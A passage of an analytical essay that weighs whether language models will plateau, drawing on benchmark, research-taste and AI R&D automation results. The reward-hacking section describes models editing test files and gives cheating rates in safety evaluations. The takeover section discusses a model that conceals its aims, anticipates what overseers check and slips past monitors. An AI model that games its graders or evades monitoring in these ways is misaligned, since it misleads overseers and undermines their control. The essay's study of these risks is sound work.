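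*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. A forum post from earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same tenfold pace, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but the slowdown had not appeared by November.

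The 27-hour horizon was measured mostly on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so it doesn't show that a model can do whatever a person does in 27 hours. It also requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for many jobs, as Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours. At a success rate of 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours.

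The choice of tasks makes a large difference to measured performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. So on this work, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person around three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure.

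Much of that difference may come from how each group measures human time. METR's programmers are new to the task, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. That could explain the whole ninefold gap at a 50% success rate, but not the larger gap at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks would put those figures 33 and 41 times as high. Dividing by ten to allow for a specialist's speed still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, so real work seems to contain more short tasks that agents get wrong.

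Success also depended heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. This counts against the simplest form of the prediction, since code is supposed to be checkable. One possible explanation is that this code has to work quickly and correctly on thousands of expensive chips, so checking it thoroughly is slow and expensive.

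### When software is very easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) covers the opposite extreme, large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt gave agents two projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, the agents had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project seemed to have beaten or nearly beaten a large closed-source program in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs, missing features and poor-quality code.

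Greenblatt estimated from this and similar demonstrations that, by March 2026, the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times as long.

He attributes the difference to a loop in which an agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails, and repeats. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. About 100 parts are broken after the first attempt. If the tests identify them and the agent tries those parts again, about 10 are broken after the second attempt, 1 after the third, and probably none after the fourth. An agent without tests would also break about 100 parts at first, but it wouldn't know which ones to fix.

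Easy checking therefore helps both in training, when the company can use the task for RL, and after release, when the model can check its own work. Greenblatt compares three kinds of task: software the model can check for itself, tasks a company can score in training but the model can't easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. In his experience, performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third.

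If RLVR were the main cause of the pattern, the larger drop would probably come between the second kind and the third, where the training signal disappears. Greenblatt's ranking suggests that being able to test and retry during use matters more. The ranking is only his impression, though, and the two causes are hard to separate because RL may have taught models to use tests well.

Tests also help less when progress requires good ideas. Greenblatt gave the agents an AI research task that had a clear score and that other people had already worked on extensively. The agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of the time adjusting details and were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue.

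METR saw something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which a stopwatch can grade almost perfectly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It let six models spend up to $10,000 each, enough at that rate to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that around 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, but that many weren't very original.

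Newer models might do much better, and speeding up a program that volunteers had worked on for two years is hard for anyone. But the result shows that a good grader isn't enough when most ideas fail, because someone still has to come up with a good one before the grader can confirm that it works.

### Judging research

METR's November tests also included work without an automatic score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated the best designs from recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than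 people.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgment more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers disagreed a lot before the discussions, when their estimated agreement was 53%. Afterward, it rose to 68% for judgments they made with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

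The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), while random guessing would average 46. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so its lead over chance may be partly luck. Almost every other model scored within the range that chance could explain. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

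So there is no sign that a year of rapid progress elsewhere carried over to this task. The test may not be entirely fair, though. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. On pairs that answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each proposal fitted it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might have reached different conclusions with more effort. The labels also record what researchers prefer, and nobody has run the experiments to see which proposals would have succeeded.

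*TastyBench* avoided that problem by asking models which of two papers would gather citations faster. Leading models were bad at this too. *TastyBench* expresses doubt that citations are a good measure of research quality, but a program can at least look them up. Training a model on millions of such pairs would show whether "taste" is hard for models or they have just had little practice.

### Measurable safety research

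Another study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had a very different outcome. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The main difference between the two studies is that the agents could try a method, measure how often the failure still occurred and try again, while a model in TASTE has to predict which proposal is better without testing anything. Subject matter doesn't explain why models beat people in one study and lost to them in the other, because both concerned AI safety research and came out of Anthropic in the same month.

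Cheap experiments can make up for poor judgment. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's ideas works, compared with one in 10 of a researcher's. If each can afford only one experiment, the researcher is twice as likely to succeed. But if the agent can afford 50, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one idea that works (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), while a researcher who can afford only one still has a 10% chance.

This supports doubts about premise 3 of the plateau view, that nothing can replace the missing ability. Repeated testing did replace it for small models and measurable failures. But the failures that worry safety researchers most may be ones that nobody has learned to measure, such as a future model that hides its intentions. In those cases someone must first decide what to measure, which is closer to what TASTE tests.

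### Errands, businesses and roads

Agents have mixed results on everyday office and household work. ShellBench tests them in a simulated environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results for leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

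The tasks behind these failures are hard to classify as checkable or uncheckable. It is easy to check whether a bill has been paid twice or whether a meeting clashes with the end of the school day, but the agents had trouble noticing that they needed to check. A company could build training environments for both situations, but the agent would still need to transfer the habit of checking to the many other situations that come up in life.

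Profit provides a numerical score for how well a model runs a business, but it arrives late and also depends on luck. RL on real companies would take a year for each attempt, and a model with a bad strategy might earn more than one with a good strategy because a competitor closed. Developers can shorten each attempt by simulating a business, but the model then learns to do well in a simulation that is only as realistic as they could make it.

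Driving and robotics have the same difficulty, so LeCun's remark about self-driving cars is weak evidence about verification. A sensor can register a crash, and a camera can usually show whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but robots can't practice quickly or inexpensively. A thousand attempts of 10 minutes each would take one robot about a week, while a data center can run a thousand attempts at a programming task at once. Besides a grader, RLVR needs attempts that are fast, inexpensive and safe to get wrong.

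### Widening what graders can score

Developers could extend RL to more kinds of work if they could grade the results. The most common way to grade such work is to have a language model score it against a rubric, which replaces the question "is it correct?" with a list of narrower ones. For a report on a company's finances, the model might check whether the figures match the accounts, whether the report mentions the main debts and whether the conclusion follows. A model can often answer each of these questions more reliably than it can judge the whole report.

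The tests of research judgment are also tests of potential graders, and the results aren't encouraging. A grader that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, would provide on average a fifth of the signal of a perfect grader, because its wrong choices would cancel out most of the right ones. A developer using it would need roughly 25 times as many comparisons as with a perfect grader to detect a small improvement with the same confidence. With human judges who are right 77% of the time, the developer would need between three and four times as many.

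Companies could afford 25 times as many comparisons in some areas, but the greater problem is that a grader's mistakes are usually systematic. If the grader prefers proposals that sound confident or repeat the question's wording, more comparisons will only teach the model to write such proposals more consistently. Baig and colleagues found evidence that models focus too much on the fit between proposal and question, a bias that RL could exploit.

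A second approach is to have models build their own tests. Greenblatt had success with this in software, and suggests that different models could write separate sets of tests so that one model's blind spot doesn't ruin the project. He is less sure that it will work for building RL environments. It isn't easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and he doesn't know how much harm training on many flawed ones would do.

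An agent can also pass a test without doing the job well. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when similar work is scored automatically. Rubrics could cover some qualities that tests miss, such as clear documentation, but they depend on less certain judgments.

### Models that satisfy the grader

The main danger in extending graders to more tasks is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. GRPO reinforces reward hacking most strongly on the hardest problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which seven fail and the eighth edits the test file so that the program appears to pass. The grader records one success out of eight, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. On an easier problem, legitimate solutions would also pass,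 which would reduce the advantage given to the cheating attempt.

Cheating remains common in finished models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string by exploiting flaws in a simulated system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried shortcuts or forbidden actions instead, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

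Gray Swan, a security startup, published rates for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. They cover 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely, even between two models from the same company. All of these companies use RL heavily, so heavy RL doesn't inevitably produce a model that cheats half the time. That is encouraging for extending RL to tasks with weaker graders. But a rate of 0.8% would still mean about eight false successes in every 1,000 runs, and these scenarios include only cheating that Gray Swan knew how to detect. The skill that lets a model find subtle flaws in a program could also help it find them in a rubric.

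Cheating also affects the comparison between tasks that can and can't be checked, because a model that exploits an automatic grader will score too high on checkable work. METR tries to prevent this by searching for suspicious runs and having several people review them before it calculates a time horizon. Formal mathematics is much less vulnerable, since Lean rejects invalid steps. Someone still has to check that the statement the model proved is the one people care about, as the dispute over the outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem illustrates.

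### Where companies put their effort

Companies may have worked harder on mathematics and programming than on anything else. Programming brings in revenue and speeds up their own research, and according to Scientific American, AI companies have been fixated on mathematical problems for over a year. On this view, models judge research proposals badly because nobody has trained them properly to do it, and the gap will close when companies do.

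This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on graders, because companies chose mathematics partly for its objective answers. The two can be told apart only on tasks where effort and ease of checking don't go together, such as writing. Millions of people use language models to write, pretraining provides more examples of good prose than of anything else, and any company would benefit from the best writer. Yet thezvi judged in late November 2026 that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at it. Research judgment is another such task, since every leading company wants to automate its research and has staff who could supply the labels. If effort were all that mattered, we would expect more progress on both.

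ShellBench is evidence against the explanation based on graders. Its errands are fairly easy to grade, but agents still do badly at them, perhaps because companies began building environments for such work later than they did for programming. If scores on errands rise quickly over the next year while scores on research judgment stay near chance, that will favor the explanation based on graders. If both rise together once companies invest in both kinds of task, the explanation based on effort will look more likely.

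Greenblatt offers a third possibility. He thinks taste comes mostly from pretraining or from RL on the same subject, and doesn't yet transfer well between subjects. He estimates that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall, so judgment would lag in any field without much RL of its own. He also thought pretraining might improve unusually fast in 2026. It did, at least as measured by OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses, but the newest models' results on TASTE show no benefit so far.

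### Why the pattern can't isolate RLVR

Even if models improved fastest on exactly the tasks that can be checked, that wouldn't prove RLVR caused the improvement. Programs and proofs are also plentiful in pretraining data, and models can use tests and proof checkers while they work. Marcus credits much of the recent progress in coding to such tools rather than to larger models. Either factor would give models an advantage on checkable tasks even if companies had never used those tasks for RL.

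The evidence available to researchers is also skewed. Naam notes that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that a computer can score, so progress on other work is likely to go unrecorded. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Evidence from famous proofs is biased in a different way, because companies announce the conjectures their models settle and have little reason to list the ones they don't.

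A proper test would start with one large base model and train copies of it with the same amount of RL, each on a different subject. Researchers would then test every copy on all the subjects, with the same tools and the same time to think. The laboratory experiments on transfer do something like this with small models, but no company has published such a comparison for a flagship model. The tools would have to be carefully matched because they can change a score without any further training. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one agent program and 38.1% in another.

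## Whether language models could take over or invent their successor

Doubters can take reassurance from the uneven record of current models only if two more claims are true. The first, a version of the plateau view's second premise, is that an AI can't do the greatest harm without the abilities models lack. The second, that view's fourth premise, is that language models won't build a system with those abilities or bring one much closer.

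### Taking over without superintelligence

Byrnes would bet against language models taking over the world, or killing everyone, without becoming "a proper superintelligence", but he finds it hard to be sure and didn't explain why he would bet that way. *Foom & Doom 1* comes closest to giving a reason. In it, he says he thinks language models will never found a company and take it from a business plan to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Existing models can do parts of this work, but a person has to keep assigning tasks and correcting the project's course. A takeover would be a similar project, made harder by people trying to stop it.

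In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, a company automates programming and then AI research. In the version that ends badly, one of the company's models conceals its aims and designs a successor that serves them. The successor is so useful that the government gives it growing influence over the economy and the armed forces. Robots gradually take over physical work, and the AI kills people once it no longer needs them.

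The AI in this scenario is superintelligent well before it takes over, so this isn't direct evidence that a less capable system could take over. But much of the AI's plan is to get people to hand over power. To do that, an AI has to pursue a hidden aim for months across many copies, anticipate what its overseers will check, and persuade officials to trust it. It also has to be good at programming and AI research. Of these tasks, only AI research clearly requires new concepts, and a weaker AI might not need to do that research itself if companies kept improving their models and giving them more authority.

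A common objection to AI takeover scenarios is that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose the power grid and chip factories it depends on. Byrnes mentions one reply, that AI could maneuver into power and people could go on building chips and robots for a few decades before it turned on them. A language model that could never found a new science might still manage this, because people would do the inventing.

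Unreliability may be a bigger obstacle to a takeover than to mathematics, because only one of 1,000 copies has to succeed at a proof, while a mistake by any of them may expose a secret plan. If each incriminating action independently has a 99.9% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all of them do is about 37% for 1,000 actions and under 1% for 5,000.

This protection depends on people watching and acting on what they see. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or 21,000 out of a billion, and about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. The blocked decisions may mostly have been ordinary mistakes, but the figures show how much access the agents already have. A model with the wrong aims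 could use that access to affect its successor without breaking into the company.

Premise 2 is therefore weaker for takeover than for superintelligence. The doubters have argued at length that language models can't form new concepts or learn on the job, but have said much less about why a takeover would require either ability.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Byrnes estimates that the next paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He can't rule out that it will come sooner, because the first large language models appeared in 2018 and GPT-4 followed only five years later. But he doubts it, based on the state of the research he follows.

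Scott Alexander reaches a similar range by a different method in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that however long something has lasted, it will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago and modern deep learning 16 years ago, so he expects a breakthrough as large as the transformer in nine years and one as large as deep learning in 16. He also gives a 25% chance that they will come within about three and five years, respectively. These figures fit a simple formula in which the chance of another breakthrough within *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one.

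| Years from 2026 | Breakthrough as large as the transformer | As large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 25 | 74% | 61% |

By this formula, less than 40% of the probability falls in Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, and the rest is split between earlier and later dates.

The rule uses no information about AI beyond two dates, and a breakthrough as large as the transformer might not supply what language models lack. If the next such breakthrough had a one in three chance of supplying it, the 36% chance within five years would fall to 12%. Alexander expects breakthroughs to come faster than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so much. He also argues that a new method could reach full scale quickly, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and companies now have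 the data centers.

He also argues that companies have little incentive to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep bringing gains. If the gains stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had, after which progress would continue from where it left off. Extrapolating from language models might then give the right date for AGI even if language models never became AGI themselves.

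That assumes one of the alternatives works. Byrnes, who expects the next paradigm to resemble the human cortex, points out that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what its six or so layers do, and that these have produced only toy simulations. One commenter on his essay concluded that if language models stalled, there would be no compelling reason to expect anything much better within 5 or 10 years. Another replied that experiments on the scale of a human brain have only recently become cheap. This second commenter estimated that a training run with as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, about 3 × 10^23 operations, cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% even if current progress fizzled.

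### Whether a language model could find it first

Byrnes expects people to do most of the inventing, with language models as one more useful tool. In 2025, he explained why nobody had yet found the simple and powerful algorithm he believes in by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which might have an elegant proof even though nobody had found one despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, so a language model has helped find the kind of idea that Byrnes said people can miss for a very long time.

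A doubter can object that nothing confirms a learning algorithm will lead to superintelligence the way a proof checker confirms a proof. But Byrnes also expects the new algorithm to need very little computing power, which would make it practical to test many candidates. He imagines researchers training a system to adult human level in a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, a common data center GPU. A company with 100,000 of them could run 10,000 tests at once, or 260,000 in a year.

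His view implies that the search would also be hard because there may be no partial success to build on. He expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. A design with one flaw might then fail much like a hopeless one, and an automated search would learn as little from it as RLVR does from a problem the model always gets wrong. A commenter objected that evolution built the brain through many changes, each of which had to be useful by itself. If so, language models might find the pieces one at a time. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version could work without doing anything that existing AI can't.

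### Fast thinking and slow learning

In a mid-2026 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter described a position between Byrnes's and the optimists'. The commenter argued that language models might fully automate the training of their successors and still improve slowly, because a model may think about 100 times as fast as a person but gains deep new skills only with each release.

Suppose that inventing the new paradigm requires 20 deep skills, each building on the one before, and that a person needs six months to learn each.

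| Who does the learning | Time per skill | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6 months | 10 years |
| A model that learns as fast as it thinks | Under 2 days | 5 weeks |
| A model that learns one skill per release, every 3 months | 3 months | 5 years |
| The same model with monthly releases | 1 month | 20 months |

With a release every three months, the model takes five years, half as long as the person, even though it thinks 100 times as fast. Thinking 1,000 times as fast wouldn't help, because the model would spend nearly all of that time waiting for the next release. Extra copies would help only with skills that don't depend on one another. If each release could add five skills at once, the process would take a year.

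The commenter concluded that language models might eventually invent superintelligence, but saw no strong reason to expect their labor to make this much easier or faster. This claim is more modest than Byrnes's, since it doesn't require models to always be worse than people at such research. It is also easier to overturn. A reliable way to update a model's weights during use would move the model from the third row of the table towards the second. Developers can look for one in small steps, and experiments with self-distillation have already had some success.

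### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". The company then tried to measure how far away this was. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

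To make the estimate, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each kind of task. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where an AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

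There is no standard method for such estimates, and an AI may judge AI's work too favorably. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged both problems. The figure also doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster, because people's parts of a project can still delay it. The most important gap for premise 4 is at level 5, which includes choosing the problem. Byrnes could accept that language models will soon lead nearly all the work of improving language models and still deny that they will think of a different kind of AI.

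Anthropic tested one part of research judgment by showing models records of research sessions, cut off just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. This is an improvement, but Anthropic picked sessions in which the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers overall. The company said Claude hadn't yet shown the taste to choose the most important problems, which is consistent with its near-chance results on TASTE.

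METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

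METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

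Even an accurate productivity figure would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that workers would have to be about 5 times as fast to double overall progress, while a claim by Anthropic implied about 40 times. If workers were 12 times as fast, progress would more than double under Redwood's conversion but less than double under Anthropic's.

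These results make it hard to argue that language models have little effect on AI research. They fit better with Byrnes's comparison to software tools, because most of the acceleration came from models assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If the slow-learning argument is right, even full recursive self-improvement wouldn't necessarily lead to a sudden leap.

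### From automated research to everything else

AI 2027 predicts that fully automated coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Reed (2026) disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, whose title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Reed argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that companies lack the data to practice most things. The internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't solve the problem. If a skill takes a million examples to learn, a method 1,000 times as efficient would need only 1,000, but a company with no examples still couldn't use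 the method.

Reed doesn't think simulation would solve the problem either. Automated researchers in a data center would have to simulate customers, voters and rivals whose preferences become known only when they act. The researchers could raise scores on their own tests without knowing whether the skill had improved. He cites programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. He concludes that general superintelligence will come only after companies put models to work throughout the economy, which takes time.

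This is a good reason to doubt the one-year timetable, but it has a weak point. Reed thinks an isolated data center couldn't even develop a good algorithm for continual learning, because that would require testing the algorithm on a varied set of real problems, like those evolution had. Byrnes observes that humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. So the problems used to select a learning algorithm needn't resemble the ones it later solves.

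A commenter on Reed's essay made a different objection, that deploying models in a few easy industries might provide enough variety for a sudden improvement in how well they generalize. Reed's argument also gives less reason to doubt a takeover than to doubt superintelligence, because a data center is a good place for models to practice hacking and AI research.

### Why a plateau would not mean safety

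Byrnes expects a catastrophe by default even if the doubters are right that language models will neither take over nor hasten their successor. He expects it to come from AI that learns as the brain does. He believes the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train one from scratch.

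Byrnes estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the training would take under 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s, each running at about 10^15 operations per second, could do that in 23 days at full speed. Byrnes therefore expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once the method is known. Monitoring large data centers would give governments only a little control over it.

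He also expects little warning. Once the new AI does anything impressive, he thinks perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research will be needed to reach superintelligence, whereas AI 2027 describes millions of person-years of work for the same progress. That research might take up to two years, or a single training run might be enough. The developers might still be testing the system and have no product to show regulators. He expects the new AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models are. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers who are trying to replace them, because those researchers can present their own work as safer.

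Byrnes describes these figures as guesses and doesn't defend the computing estimate in the essay. But nothing in the plateau view rules them out.

Ryan Greenblatt challenged this scenario in the comments. He expects weaker versions of the new paradigm to come first, possibly combined with language models, and to need huge amounts of computing power before anyone makes them efficient. He thinks someone will use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He doesn't accept that a simple core implies a short development time, because modern language models took many years of research even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

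Greenblatt also disputed Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to far surpass it. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. From the training record of a related program, AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects slower gains in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation when AI matches the best people. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times as much.

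The two also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could train a brain-like system partly on human data, as they do language models, so that it becomes useful earlier and improves more gradually. Byrnes thinks this would hold the system back. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, and a module in her brain that made her repeat his words would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answered that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use the data.

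Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played well but were overtaken by a better method. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the analogy held, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrived, and the new paradigm would take a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. Governments would then have more warning than Byrnes expects, and large data centers to monitor.

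## Predictions and bets against their outcomes

Nobody can tell yet whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right about the next paradigm. But doubters and believers have also made forecasts about language models, and many of those can now be checked.

### Wyeth's bet against Kokotajlo

Cole Wyeth, a PhD student at the University of Waterloo who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, commented on AI 2027, "I expect this to start not happening right away." In 2025 he bet Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, that progress on METR's time horizons would stall, with the threshold set at eight hours by 2027.

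Wyeth suspected that much of the apparent progress came from companies fitting their models to benchmarks, and he trusted METR to expose this before its measurements reached eight hours. He also thought that longer tasks would require a model to build a detailed understanding of the problem, and he expected progress to stop at tasks of between 4 and 16 hours. Some evidence supported him. Models could finish Pokémon games only with elaborate help, and when METR reviewed four pieces of code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed their tests, it found none good enough to use as they were.

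In late 2025, Wyeth wrote that his account of language models from less than a year earlier didn't hold up very well. He had underestimated how far models that reason in writing could scale. He had also been very skeptical that RL would "just happen" to work with the same techniques as text prediction. He now thought companies could reliably turn money into capabilities by training transformers. He suspected that hoping the obstacles were real had biased him against treating the companies as competent.

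METR's score for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 settled the bet. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had reached about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In it, a METR researcher admits that forecasts from January 2026 looked too cautious within weeks. Redwood Research called the measurement at the start of 2026 unreliable, but later models passed eight hours by a wide margin. Wyeth conceded, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. Wyeth said he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though not only, or even mainly, because of METR's measurements. He thought one of his predictions had held up, namely that companies would struggle to make models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

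### What the lost bet counts against

While the bet was still open, another doubter wrote that he would have taken Kokotajlo's side. He expected an eight-hour horizon by early 2026 or sooner, but was about 80% confident that language models weren't on the way to AGI. He argued that a language model might retrieve a stored solution and adapt it where a person would need to work out a new understanding of the problem, and that nobody knew how long a task could be before this stopped working.

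The two doubters disagreed about the measure, so its result should affect their views differently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that task lengths will stall before eight hours. They expect that METR would report eight hours 5% of the time if this were true, through some error, and 90% of the time if it were false. After such a report, their belief should fall to about 5%. Suppose they also think there is a 50% chance that language models will always lack some essential ability, and that METR would report eight hours 70% of the time if this were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The same report should lower this belief only to about 44%.

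The loss counts more against Wyeth's reasoning than against the plateau view in general. He had expected the missing ability to limit the length of tasks models could complete, and he was wrong. Either models could build the understanding he had in mind, or eight hours of programming didn't require it, in which case the ability matters less than he thought.

The other doubter set a looser limit. He guessed that the retrieval trick would run out, or that companies would run out of data and computing power, before models could do month-long tasks. In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that models could already do software tasks lasting between a month and several years, provided the work was easy to check and needed no new ideas. The second condition matters because retrieval should work best on tasks that need no new ideas. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* also points out that several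 people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on everything before it, but they can divide up a project that takes weeks. A month-long horizon may therefore measure how well a model organizes many smaller tasks.

### Ruthenis's predictions

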